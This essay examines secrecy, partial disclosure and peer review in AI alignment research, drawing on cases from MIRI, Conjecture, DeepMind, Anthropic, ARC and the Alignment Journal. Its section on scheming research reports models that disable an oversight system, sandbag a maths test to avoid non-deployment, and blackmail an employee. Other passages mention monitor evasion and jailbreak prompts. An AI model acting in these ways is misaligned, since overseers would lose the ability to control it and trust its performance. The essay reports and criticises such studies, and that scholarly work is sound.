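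Conjecture explained the short lists with some arithmetic. If each of 30 people has a 95 per cent chance of keeping every secret, the chance that all of them do is 0.95³⁰, or 21 per cent. With five people it would be 77 per cent. (This treats leaks as independent, although people who see a colleague talk freely may start to do so themselves.)

Conjecture's policy has two good features that MIRI's lacked, by Taylor's account. Employees may tell one another that they are working on something secret, and the rules are written down, so nobody has to remember what an executive said in a meeting. Everyone at Conjecture also discusses the policy once a quarter, when project leaders check that their access lists are up to date.

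The quarterly review doesn't require anyone to ask whether a secret project should stay secret. One person can start a secret project, but everyone has to agree to open it. If each of six members independently has a 90 per cent chance of agreeing, all six will agree only 53 per cent of the time, and the outsiders still have to vote. The outsiders can stop Conjecture from publishing something dangerous, but they can't make it publish something harmless that it would rather keep secret for commercial reasons.

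The policy also increases research debt inside the company, because members of secret and private projects are expected by default to share information by talking and avoid writing it down. Conjecture acknowledges in its document that sharing ideas makes researchers more effective, that most ideas are useful only as "brain food" for other people, and that keeping secrets is emotionally hard. The document names two colleagues in whom employees could confide.

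### What the leading companies hold back

Google DeepMind's restrictions on publishing seem more commercially motivated. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had made it harder for researchers to publish, to protect its competitive edge. The newspaper had spoken to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). "Strategic" papers on generative AI had to wait six months, and researchers often had to convince several staff members that a paper was worth publishing. One researcher could not imagine the company now releasing "the transformer papers", which introduced the design behind most language models, according to the passage quoted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025).

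A fixed six-month wait makes more sense for protecting a commercial lead, which may be gone by then, than for preventing harm, because a dangerous method is usually still dangerous six months later. According to *Shifting Tides*, DeepMind defended its policy by saying that telling researchers early what they could publish saved them wasted effort, and that it still published hundreds of papers a year. Both claims can be true of a rule whose main purpose is commercial.

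DeepMind appears to have withheld some research to protect its reputation. Researchers told the Financial Times that it had held back work showing its own models performing worse, according to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. Conjecture's policy excludes this kind of secrecy, which is the most worrying kind for alignment because the most useful finding there is often that a model behaves badly. DeepMind reportedly also held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, possibly out of caution, courtesy or fear of retaliation. All these accounts come from a single newspaper story with anonymous sources.

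Companies can also protect knowledge that nobody has written down. Some senior DeepMind researchers who leave must wait up to a year before joining a competitor, according to TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025). The longest waits are twice as long as the embargo on papers.

Companies are more open about alignment than about how they train their best models. Anthropic and OpenAI each run a blog for alignment research, which includes notes too short or too early for a paper. In 2025 they tested each other's models and published the results. The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* reported that Anthropic found OpenAI's o3 better aligned than its own models. A company that cared only about its image would not have published that finding, but this is one favourable example, chosen by the companies themselves.

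Counting papers doesn't settle how open a company is. Google (2025) says it has produced more than 300 research papers on AI responsibility and safety, a category much broader than alignment. Even a careful count of each company's alignment papers would cover only published work. To work out the share a company withheld, someone would need to know how much research it had done, including failed projects.

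### Announcing a result without its method

Researchers can withhold a result and still disclose that it exists. In 2026, Anthropic made findings about cryptography public in three ways. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* described attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Anthropic could publish the details because the attacks didn't affect any system in use.

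On 16 November 2026, Anthropic gave several cryptographers a set of findings to check before publication. The findings were about lattice cryptography, the basis of leading systems meant to withstand quantum computers. Two weeks later, on the day Anthropic's papers came out, the cryptographers published an assessment through the Cryptography Incident Review Group, whose 21 members serve in a personal capacity. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concluded that a new quantum attack was important in theory, but would take vastly more computation against the current US standards than earlier attacks, which were already impractical.

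Anthropic and OpenAI revealed much less about a separate discovery. On 5 December they said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They didn't name the algorithms, and they withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They had already told the US government. Two days before the statement, Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told journalists that the "discovery is new, and that discovery is valid". *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reported that his agency had learned of it from its US partner through classified channels. Whitehouse's confirmation is better evidence than the companies' word alone, but it isn't a second independent check unless his agency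 examined the mathematics itself.

The public could act on this announcement without seeing the methods. Replacements for the vulnerable systems already existed, and the two companies said the weaknesses didn't affect the new US standards. They planned to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027. Secrecy therefore gave people time to switch to the replacements. It probably won't last, because two companies had already found weaknesses separately. The joint statement cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The companies used that argument to defend doing the research, but they still withheld the methods.

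Partial disclosure also caused confusion. Otto (2026), in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*, reported that rumours about AI and encryption were circulating before anyone had offered public evidence of a practical break. When the US National Security Agency (NSA) issued a warning on 2 December, it didn't make clear whether it meant Anthropic's lattice papers from two days before. This mattered because the lattice results concerned the replacements for current encryption, which the NSA wanted people to adopt faster. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, described a week of conflicting warnings that unsettled markets. An Axios column, which interstice (2026) reposted as *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, said that the secret had held for months before the NSA issued its warning, sooner than the companies expected.

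### What a similar arrangement for alignment would need

The cryptographic warning was useful because everyone knew how to respond to it. Announcing a way to make AI accept correction, without revealing the method, would help nobody build a safer system. Partial disclosure therefore suits alignment warnings better than solutions. For instance, a company that finds a way for models to evade a common monitoring method could say which method fails and on what kinds of model, without explaining how the evasion works. Other developers could then stop relying on that method.

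Outsiders would also need a way to check the claim. Some attacks on cryptography are very easy to check. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) points out that anyone could run the code for the HAWK attack and see whether it recovers the secret keys. Subtler results are harder to check, and even a computer-checked proof needs an expert to confirm that the theorem means what people think it means. As with the HAWK attack, a checker with access to a model can directly test a claim that it evades a particular monitor. There is no similar test for a claim that a training method will keep future systems safe. Even in interpretability, *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues) argues that researchers have no standard way to audit experiments. It cites two papers that reached conflicting conclusions about the same behaviour, and a third that found both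 partly right but impossible to compare. Checkers and authors would have to agree on a test before the authors revealed their result.

Finding the right checkers would be difficult. Rival companies have the expertise, but when Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models, those models were already available to customers. Allowing that is much easier than handing over an unpublished method. Government institutes can keep secrets, but their staff may not be free to publish a verdict. Academics serving in a personal capacity, as CIRG's members do, would be more independent, but they would need time and secure access to the models. The cryptographers took two weeks, with some help from AI models, and they had a mature theory to work with.

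The checkers should be able to object to secrecy as well as to publication. Conjecture's outsiders could only block a release, so a company could use such a panel to make a trade secret look responsible. A better panel could state publicly that a result was valid but not dangerous enough to withhold. It could also ask for the kind of record that CIRG requested from AI companies, covering what they tried, which systems resisted attack and how much effort they spent on each. In alignment, a list of failed methods would save other teams months and rarely help anyone build a more powerful model.

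Every withheld result would also need a date for reconsidering the decision and somebody working on a defence in the meantime. In the cryptographic case, engineers are replacing vulnerable systems. If an alignment group withholds a result and nobody is working on a defence, it only postpones the danger and leaves safety researchers without the result.

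## How written work lets others find errors

Outsiders can't correct research they never see, so nobody outside MIRI could work out why its secret programme failed. But publishing research doesn't guarantee that anyone will find its mistakes. For that, the author must state a definite claim, and readers must be able to separate the premises behind it so that they can reject one and keep the rest. Readers also need the evidence, which may be a proof, a set of data or the exact instructions an experimenter gave a model. Somebody able to judge the work must also have a reason to look at it closely.

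| Kind of work | Why mistakes survive |
|---|---|
| Unwritten | Listeners remember different versions of the claim, and the author can move between them without noticing |
| Obscure | Readers can't tell which premise the conclusion depends on, so they give up or attack the wrong one |
| Clear, but without its data or proofs | Readers know what to doubt but can't test it |
| Unread | Nobody with the right knowledge has looked |

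Clear writing and a larger audience both make it more likely that someone will find an error. Suppose, for illustration, that a paper contains one serious mistake and each competent reader has a 10 per cent chance of noticing it. The chance that at least one reader notices it is 57 per cent with eight readers and 96 per cent with 30. If obscure writing cuts each reader's chance to 2 per cent, those figures fall to 15 and 45 per cent. This assumes that readers notice mistakes independently, but people who trained together tend to miss the same ones, so one reader from a neighbouring field may help as much as several more colleagues.

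Authors often find the first mistakes themselves. A speaker can rush through a weak step without colleagues objecting, but in a written proof the gap is visible. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*, wrote that putting an idea into code "helps vet the idea" and reveals problems that arise only in practice. He was discussing a project to make a theorem-proving program reason about itself, which had run into many problems, though mostly in the software rather than the idea.

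### Five results and twelve reviewers

Journals and conferences assign people to read papers, and funders can too. In 2016 Open Philanthropy was deciding whether to support MIRI, whose research it had found especially hard to evaluate. It asked MIRI for five of its best results from the previous 18 months, all from the agent foundations agenda.

Four technical advisors took part: Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Chris Olah and Dario Amodei. Two of them reviewed each of the four results that existed in writing. Open Philanthropy also recruited seven computer science professors and one graduate student as outside reviewers. One of its staff, Daniel Dewey, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda and its relevance to safe AI. Staff and advisors then met for a day to compare their impressions.

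Even with money to spend, the funder struggled to find qualified readers. It found only one outside reviewer for Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar's paper on theorem-proving software. That reviewer estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to begin such a project immediately.

Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress, and that the agenda had little potential to reduce the risks of advanced AI compared with other research it might fund. It called the second conclusion particularly tentative. It compared all the work it had reviewed to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisors also strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years, an objection that better exposition alone would not have answered.

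Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 for one year. It had considered $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers. It made the grant despite the unfavourable verdict partly because it doubted that verdict. MIRI had worked on the problem for years when few others did, and Christiano, the advisor who had thought about it longest, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work. Open Philanthropy also wanted more people and more approaches in the field, and it wanted to recognise MIRI's early work in describing the alignment problem.

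### A hole in Lemma 7

The review also found a mathematical problem that MIRI had missed. One of the papers, *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, is about making forecasts when the answers may arrive very late. Its main theorem depends on Lemma 7. According to Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), an outside reviewer found several gaps in the lemma's proof and wrote that nobody could establish the results as they stood.

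The authors had applied a limit on probability that holds for a number fixed in advance to a number that itself depended on chance. For example, the chance of rolling at least a six on a die is one in six, but if you set the target after the roll to whatever came up, you are certain to reach it. The authors had also assumed, without proof, that a certain sequence was a Markov chain, meaning that its past affects its future only through its present state. The reviewer also suspected that one quantity contained information about later events, which would undermine another step.

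Before the reviews, Soares had told the funder he would be "quite surprised" if anyone found serious technical flaws. Afterwards he agreed that the proof was "a bit lax". Jessica Taylor, one of the paper's authors, wrote clarifications of the Markov chain claim and the question about later events, and MIRI added them to the public version. In his reply, Soares didn't mention the misapplied limit, for which the reviewer had already suggested a repair. The reviewer had expected the whole proof to be fixable with considerable effort, so the theorem was probably true even though its proof was flawed. But other researchers who built on the proof could have carried the flaw into their own work.

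The second outside reviewer found the same paper generally well written, but complained that its loose arguments made for "good light reading" and confused anyone who examined them critically.

Reviewers make mistakes too. The reviewer who found the gaps asked why the paper hadn't used the simplest standard forecasting method. Soares answered that the paper already contained an example designed to make that method fail. Anyone can look up the example and decide who was right, which they couldn't do if the two had talked on the phone. In another exchange, an advisor caught an overstatement about probability in one of Soares's blog posts. Soares called it a good point and explained the narrower claim he had meant.

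### The result without a paper

MIRI thought its fifth result, logical induction, was more impressive than its older work, but no outside reviewer saw it. MIRI hadn't written it up, and had asked Open Philanthropy to keep it confidential while the funder was recruiting reviewers. Dewey and Christiano heard a presentation in person and wrote their own assessments.

This gap affected how reviewers saw two of the other papers. Both are about assigning probabilities to mathematical claims that nobody has worked out yet, such as whether a very late digit of pi is a 5. The method in *Inductive Coherence* respects logical relationships, so the probabilities of claims that exclude one another never add up to more than 1. The method in the paper on delays learns from patterns, so after seeing many digits of pi, it should give a 5 the same probability as a 3. Soares explained that the simplest ways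 of achieving these two things conflicted, and that attempts to combine their advantages led to logical induction. The reviewers had judged the two papers without seeing what they were for, and Soares agreed with them that neither was compelling alone.

The finished paper, which MIRI released in September 2016, defines a criterion short enough to state in a sentence. It treats probabilities as prices in a betting market. A method of assigning probabilities passes if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits against it while risking only a limited amount. A critic can look for such a trader, or argue that this is the wrong standard for good reasoning. Someone who had heard only that MIRI had a promising result could not have raised either objection.

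MIRI (2016) called the reviews "generally negative" and most of the criticisms reasonable. It remained more confident than the reviewers that the earlier papers were important steps. It suggested that the reviewers might not have seen this because "our exposition is weak", or because the importance of the results was hard to judge from the papers alone.

### When reviewers would be unimpressed either way

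MIRI had predicted the outcome before the reviews, telling Open Philanthropy that reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for, whether or not MIRI had made substantial progress.

If that was right, bad reviews were no evidence against the research. A test is informative only to the extent that its results are more likely under one hypothesis than another. Suppose a funder thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a group has made real progress. The table uses invented figures to show the funder's estimate after a review.

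| Chance of an unimpressed reviewer if there is progress | The same chance if there is none | Estimate after an unimpressed review | Estimate after an impressed review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 per cent | 90 per cent | 50 per cent | 50 per cent |
| 80 per cent | 95 per cent | 46 per cent | 80 per cent |
| 40 per cent | 90 per cent | 31 per cent | 86 per cent |

In the top row, the funder learns nothing from either a good or a bad review. In the middle row, which is closer to what MIRI seems to have meant, a bad review still matters very little, but a good one matters a lot because it is rare. The bottom row describes papers whose merits are easier to see, so good research gets good reviews more often and bad research is easier to identify.

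MIRI forecast that its papers would make the same impression whether the work was good or bad, so reviewers should not have lowered their opinion of the research much because of them. But MIRI was also admitting a fault in its presentation, since the papers leave out the evidence that distinguishes good work from bad. Making the forecast in advance was honest, and better than inventing an excuse later. It still doesn't help a donor, because a group with nothing to show could accurately make the same forecast.

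In an email that Soares published with his own comments, Yudkowsky argued that good alignment research might look unimpressive because the useful ideas would have very simple cores, and a reviewer who hadn't struggled with the problem for five years would think, "Oh I could have thought of that." This does happen in mathematics, but an author can show why a simple idea was hard to find by describing the attempts that failed, as the paper on delays did with its example. The main thing missing from MIRI's papers was an explanation of why the mathematics would make AI safer, which was the premise that mattered most to the funder. One advisor noted that the Fallenstein and Kumar paper made only brief allusions to safety, and another found no account of it in *Inductive Coherence*. Soares recalled that the first of these papers left out the AI motivation entirely. He found it really difficult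 to convey the half-formed intuitions behind his choice of problems.

One outside review was also better than MIRI expected. Soares had put the chance of a good outside review at between 8 and 25 per cent for each of the four written papers, and at 10 per cent for Fallenstein and Kumar's. Its reviewer called the results an important milestone and the paper "exceptionally well-written". The paper also came with working software and had already passed review at a conference, so clear prose wasn't the only reason for its success. But a reader with the right background could evidently recognise good technical work by MIRI without a long conversation.

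### One enthusiastic reader

In October 2017, about a year after the logical induction paper appeared, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. The annual amount was two and a half times the previous one and was meant to cover about half of MIRI's budget. One of Open Philanthropy's main reasons was a very positive review of the paper by a machine learning researcher who was interested in AI safety and had an outstanding reputation in the wider field and with at least one of the funder's close advisors. Open Philanthropy had previously found nobody comparably qualified who was as excited about MIRI's technical work.

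The other reason, unrelated to the research, was that Open Philanthropy had by then made several more grants in AI safety, so it worried less that a large one would look like an outsized endorsement of MIRI's approach. It wouldn't normally have made such a grant because of one review, and it was still sceptical after considering its advisors' views together. But it now had a more robust case that the research had a "nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable. When it later made a grant of $2,652,500 over two years, its view of the advantages and drawbacks was much the same.

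This fits the middle row of the table, where one impressed expert outweighs several unimpressed ones. It also shows that a write-up can reach the person who happens to see the point, which a private presentation can't. But the size of the effect depends on how many experts looked, and Open Philanthropy's short explanation doesn't give that number. With the figures in that row, the estimate rises to 80 per cent after learning that one particular reviewer was impressed, to 75 per cent after learning only that at least one of five was, and to just 61 per cent if it was at least one of 20.

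Dunja, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that a much larger grant had come with a much shorter justification. The paper hadn't appeared in a peer-reviewed journal, and the grant was more than twice the size of a prestigious European award for researchers starting their own groups. When Dunja asked for the criteria, Open Philanthropy said it had relied largely on the expert's reasoning, but didn't have permission to share that reasoning or the expert's name. It may have had good reasons for promising confidentiality, but outsiders couldn't check the argument that helped bring in $3.75 million the way they could check Lemma 7 against the 2016 criticism of it.

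### A prize for surviving counterexamples

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that Christiano founded after advising on the MIRI grant, made more effort to tell readers how to prove it wrong. In late 2021 it published a report on "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting an AI to answer honestly when it knows something people can't see. In the report's main example, an AI predicts what a security camera pointed at a diamond will show. A thief might put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, and the AI might know this when the people watching do not. The centre wanted a way to train a "reporter", a component that answers questions using what the AI knows. But training might instead produce a reporter that gives whatever answer a person watching the video would believe.

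In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center invited outsiders to propose training methods. *Prizes for ELK proposals* listed the features of every imaginary situation that had defeated earlier methods. A proposal won at least $5,000 if it survived all of them, so that the centre would need a new counterexample to defeat it. The top prize of $50,000 was for a promising idea the centre hadn't considered, or one that took a new idea to defeat. Entrants had to describe their methods precisely enough for someone to implement them.

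Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports that 25 people submitted 30 proposals in the first round, and eight of them shared $70,000. The centre's *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals by the end of the contest. The centre awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000. The prizes averaged about $7,800, and nobody won the top prize.

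One of the winning ideas shows how the process worked. It was to penalise a reporter whose answers change a lot when the AI's internal state has changed very little. Suppose the thief raises the false picture faster on each attempt, until it goes up between two frames of the video. An honest reporter will give almost the same answer for the last visible attempt and the first invisible one, but a reporter that imitates human viewers will switch from saying the diamond is gone to saying it is safe.

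The centre replied that an AI might store its knowledge as something like sentences. Adding the word "not" barely changes a sentence but can reverse its meaning, so an honest reporter would also have to change its answer abruptly. The proposer had a clear idea, and the counterexample showed anyone who wanted to rescue it which premise had failed: that small changes inside the AI correspond to small changes in the world.

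The contest tested how well the report explained the problem more than how hard the problem was. The number and quality of entries surprised the centre, and several contained tricks or counterexamples it hadn't seen. But most explored approaches it had already considered, and the proposals resembled one another more than it had expected. Outsiders had evidently understood the report well enough to retrace much of the centre's reasoning in a few weeks. Going further was harder, and the problem remained unsolved.

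The centre also both judged proposals and looked for counterexamples to them. It admitted to "fuzzy judgment calls" and slightly inconsistent standards. Because it wanted methods that would work even in the worst case, a proposal could fail over a situation that never occurs in practice. Some entrants wanted to contest its rulings. One posted two rough ideas in the comments on *Prizes for ELK proposals* and asked the centre to explain why they didn't qualify, which was possible because the centre had published the counterexamples that it thought covered them.

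### A popular method against a simple one

Prizes and grants give people a reason to look for errors in someone else's work. Researchers at Google DeepMind had a different reason in 2025, because they had invested heavily in sparse autoencoders and wanted to know whether to continue. Interpretability researchers had widely adopted the method since 2023. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a language model's internal activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at any moment. Researchers hoped that each feature would match a concept the model really uses.

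This hope was hard to test because nobody has a list of a model's true concepts to compare with the features. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, who posted their results that March, derived a testable prediction from it. If the features capture the concepts the model is using, a few of them should be enough to recognise harmful requests, even in unfamiliar forms. They compared detectors built from these features with a linear probe, a much simpler detector trained directly on all the model's internal activity.

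They trained the detectors on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from different sources, including new "jailbreaks" (wordings designed to get round a model's safeguards) and harmless prompts that looked dangerous. The linear probe was nearly perfect on both sets. A detector using a single feature couldn't fit the training examples. One using about 20 features did well on familiar kinds of prompt but distinctly worse on the new ones. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

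The autoencoders did help in one way, by revealing accidental differences between the harmful and harmless training prompts, such as a tendency to end in brackets. Smith and colleagues then removed these differences. Otherwise the linear probe might have learned the wrong cue, so the comparison was slightly unfair to the autoencoders. The team thought they could plausibly have found the differences in other ways. They decided to set aside basic research on autoencoders for now, and suggested that the field had over-invested in them.

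Other work gave similar results. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that simple methods could match several of the autoencoders' apparent successes. This confirmation wasn't entirely independent, since two of the five authors had also worked on the DeepMind study. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers described being "initially tricked by promising results" until they tried hard to find a strong alternative and the improvements disappeared. Their findings were "substantially more negative" than those in their post a few months earlier. The correction is more credible because they had wanted the autoencoders to perform better.

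Smith and colleagues chose an informal post because they didn't think the material suited a paper. Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, soon objected that even a perfect autoencoder might not produce a better detector of this kind. He thought the experiment tested whether detectors generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts, not whether autoencoders find the right concepts. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that the experiment was only part of the reason for the change of mind. The researcher said that several other practical tests had also failed, and that it shouldn't be so hard to find uses for a method that works well.

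The exchange narrowed the disagreement. Marks accepted that people who had hoped for a complete and accurate catalogue of a model's concepts should now be much less hopeful. A DeepMind author described autoencoders as one more way to find patterns in data, useful for suggesting hypotheses, and Marks largely agreed. They still differed over what interpretability is mainly for. Marks also regretted leaving his views on which applications to test in "cranky google doc comments and slack messages", where most people choosing applications couldn't see them.

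Another commenter recalled earlier evidence that few people had noticed. In 2023 the commenter's group had found that linear probes were excellent at classification but mostly relied on accidental cues, and that an even simpler method worked well both for classification and for steering a model. The group hadn't tested autoencoders, which were just appearing. It published the results as the twelfth figure of a long paper on another subject. The commenter thought a separate paper might have helped, and it probably would have, since researchers could have compared autoencoders with strong simple methods from the start.

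### Clear claims that stayed wrong

Clear, famous work can also be wrong for years. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) describes a case from the 1960s and 1970s, when researchers tried to teach language to apes. Allen and Beatrix Gardner raised a chimpanzee called Washoe, who learned 132 signs and famously signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan. Francine Patterson credited a gorilla, Koko, with more than 1,000 signs. By 1978 many linguists and primatologists thought they were close to a breakthrough.

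Anyone could understand the claim, and it interested plenty of able people, but the evidence was missing. Researchers wrote down the most impressive signs they saw, but didn't record how often the animals produced nonsense or work out what chance would produce. For example, a reader of the swan story couldn't tell how many odd pairs of signs Washoe had made that day.

Herbert Terrace, a psychologist who had hoped to confirm the claim with a chimpanzee named Nim, recorded every interaction and counted the signs. The videos showed that the trainers were prompting Nim without realising it. Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs begging for an orange, with no grammar. Funding for the subject collapsed after Terrace published. Finding the error had taken about ten years from the first reports on Washoe, partly because a sceptic couldn't check those reports from a library and had to raise another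 chimpanzee.

Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, see similar habits in research on whether AI systems "scheme", meaning that they covertly and strategically pursue goals their developers don't want. They criticise the research available in mid-2025 for relying too much on anecdotes, lacking control conditions, using unclear theories and attributing human motives to models. They say they want better methods because they take the risk seriously.

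In one experiment, researchers told a model to achieve its goal "at all costs" and then let it discover that its developers wanted something else. The model sometimes disabled a system for overseeing it. Because the researchers published the instruction, a critic can ask whether this behavior reveals the model's own tendencies or just obedience to a forceful instruction. The critic can then test the answer quickly by removing the instruction and running the experiment again.

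Another disputed premise is that the reasoning a model writes out before answering records what it is thinking. Some researchers accept this, and cite passages in which a model appears to plan a deception. But in experiments where a hint changed a model's answer, the written reasoning mentioned the hint only 20 to 30 per cent of the time. If the reasoning often leaves out what influenced the answer, it is also weaker evidence of a hidden intention. Some people read the omissions themselves as attempts to deceive, so the same finding can seem to support either side until somebody specifies what would count as evidence against scheming.

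The criticism doesn't apply equally to every study. One had a proper control, since the experimenters tested models on mathematics questions with and without a warning that a high score would stop their developers from deploying them. The models did worse with the warning. A researcher who had helped start this line of work welcomed the critical paper, understood its main complaint to be that the studies were preliminary, and agreed that later ones should be more rigorous.

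Clear writing can make some errors harder to notice. A transcript in which a model blackmails an employee is vivid and easy to understand and share. But the model might do this in one run out of 100 or in 90, and readers can't tell which unless the experimenters also report the runs in which it didn't.

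## Peer review, and how the demand for legible work steers research

Experimenters will often add omitted null results if a reviewer asks, but much alignment writing never goes through peer review. *Understanding AI alignment research* (2022) collected 2,138 posts from the AI Alignment Forum, about twice its combined total of 707 arXiv papers and 372 full-length manuscripts from elsewhere. It also found that different subfields rely mainly on different forms of communication, so someone who reads only papers gets a lopsided picture of the field.

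The AI Alignment Forum's founders wrote, in a passage that the EA Forum quotes, that two decades earlier they might have invested heavily in a conference or a journal, but that an online forum promised "much faster and more comprehensive forms of peer-review". They were right about the speed, but forum comments are much less comprehensive because readers choose what to examine. A few posts attract very thorough criticism, and many get none.

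Conferences have the opposite weakness. They find reviewers for every paper, but those reviewers are often not experts in its subject. The Reinforcement Learning Journal (2026), which publishes the papers of a conference on training systems by reward, gave this as a reason for dropping its single annual deadline in October. When organisers assign all the reviewers at once, they match papers to whoever is available rather than to experts. This probably affects alignment papers more than most, since few reviewers know the subject.

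### Shimi's proposal and a physicist's complaint

In 2021 Adam Shimi proposed a journal of AI alignment. Shimi argued that work such as logical induction was hard to get into machine learning conferences, and that authors who posted only on arXiv or the Forum rarely got deep feedback. In Shimi's view, the only real peer review by people who knew the subject happened in private documents. A journal that published its reviews would let readers see that criticism and let authors without the right connections receive it.

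Shimi's journal would have named its reviewers, on the grounds that people in a small field can guess who they are anyway. At least one reviewer of each paper would have come from a different part of alignment. Authors would also have had to explain how their work helped to align AI. Open Philanthropy's advisors had found that explanation missing from some of MIRI's papers.

Several commenters were unconvinced. One, who had published a few physics papers, said the only useful thing a reviewer had ever told them was that an equation contained a typo, and considered the rest gatekeeping. Another distinguished feedback from quality control. They thought the most valuable feedback is a suggestion to combine one idea with another, and that such suggestions come up much more often in conversation and comments on drafts than in formal reviews.

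The distinction is a good one, but quality control still has value. The outside reviewer found gaps in Lemma 7 that MIRI's researchers hadn't noticed. That reviewer was a specialist whom a funder had recruited. The physicist's experience shows what authors get when nobody recruits a specialist, and the physicist later came to think that peer review could be good if done right.

Other objections concerned prestige. A new journal would start with very little, and safety researchers were already dismissing papers because they had appeared in an existing journal on artificial general intelligence. One commenter thought the field should wait one and a half to three years, until it had more professors at leading universities and the conferences were turning away a lot of good work. The commenter thought researchers could tolerate some pressure to write more conventional papers until then, but acknowledged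 that work like logical induction was very hard to publish at those conferences.

### The Alignment Journal

After a five-year wait for the field, Dan MacKinlay and Jess Riedel announced the Alignment Journal in 2026. They manage it with philanthropic funding. Its senior editors include professors at MIT, Stanford and University College London, and Paul Christiano is one of its advisors.

The Alignment Journal concentrates on theory and concepts. According to its statement of scope, a submission should make a claim that would still matter if any particular model, dataset or benchmark disappeared. Theorems qualify, and so does a conceptual argument "precise enough to be wrong". The editors want more negative results, including failed attempts to formalise an idea, if the author can state why they failed. They will also accept a synthesis of existing work if it is insightful enough, even if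 it isn't strictly new. Olah and Carter had complained that journals rejected this kind of writing.

The most original feature is the "reviewer abstract", now called a review summary. One reviewer of each accepted paper writes a few paragraphs for people deciding whether to read it, covering its strengths, its weaknesses and who would benefit. The organisers tried this out on the proceedings of ODYSSEY, a 2025 alignment conference. One paper presented a mathematical model of how AI systems acquire general abilities. According to its abstract, such abilities "emerge abruptly" once a system is large enough. The reviewer, Rif Saurous, added two points that a reader could take hours to work out: nothing in the model learns, since it describes only the best way to divide up a fixed capacity, and the paper doesn't explain why so many general mechanisms appear suddenly above the threshold.

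Another ODYSSEY paper dealt with updateless decision theory, which Dai proposed in 2009. According to its abstract, the first proofs that an agent using this theory would choose to keep it, rather than switch to another, were published in 2025. The reviewer warned that the paper's theorems rest on strong assumptions and that its framework suits updateless theories better than their rivals.

Authors don't have to agree with a reviewer's abstract, but they can withdraw the paper if they can't persuade the reviewers or editors to change it. This may tempt reviewers to soften their criticism, although the organisers saw very little conflict at ODYSSEY. A more serious limitation is that only accepted papers get an abstract. Other researchers can infer a rejection from the public list of submissions, but they won't learn what was wrong with the paper.

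Reviewers are anonymous while they discuss a paper, so that a junior researcher can criticise a senior one without fear. If the editors accept the paper, they publish the reviewers' names by default. The organisers admit that a reviewer who unfairly gets a good paper rejected therefore stays anonymous.

### What a careful review costs

Most journals don't pay reviewers and often struggle to get them to read closely or reply on time. ODYSSEY offered $200 for a useful review, $400 for an excellent one and $100 for writing the abstract. With 2.5 reviews per paper at an average of $300, that comes to about $850 a paper. The Alignment Journal considers about $3,000 a paper reasonable, which would add between 1.5 and 6 per cent to the $50,000 to $200,000 that it says a typical American research paper costs to produce.

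The organisers published a sample pay schedule. A reviewer would earn $100 plus $20 a page, or twice that for an excellent review. They would earn another $100 for each week they finished before the four-week deadline, and $300 for writing the abstract. For a 20-page paper, the payments would be as follows:

| | Ordinary review, one week early | Excellent review, two weeks early, with the abstract |
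|---|---|---|
| Base pay | $500 | $500 |
| Bonus for quality | – | $500 |
| Bonus for speed | $100 | $200 |
| Writing the abstract | – | $300 |
| Total | $600 | $1,500 |

A reviewer of this paper who needs two extra weeks to turn an ordinary review into an excellent one loses $200 and gains $500, so the payment schedule rewards care. For a five-page paper, the quality bonus is only $200, so the same delay would cancel it out. This is a problem because a short proof can take as long to check as a long experimental paper. With the abstract included, 2.5 ordinary reviews of a 20-page paper, each a week early, would cost $1,800, so an average of $3,000 would require many excellent reviews or many long papers.

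Even at $3,000, a review could easily pay for itself. If other researchers would otherwise spend $100,000 building on a mistake, the review needs only a 3 per cent chance of preventing it. It is less clear whether paying reviewers improves their reviews. At ODYSSEY the first reports came promptly, but replies after the conference were slow, and the organisers couldn't separate the effect of the promised payments from that of the conference deadline. Some government researchers and foreign students can't accept payment. The journal plans to let reviewers direct their fee to a charity, but this is a weaker incentive.

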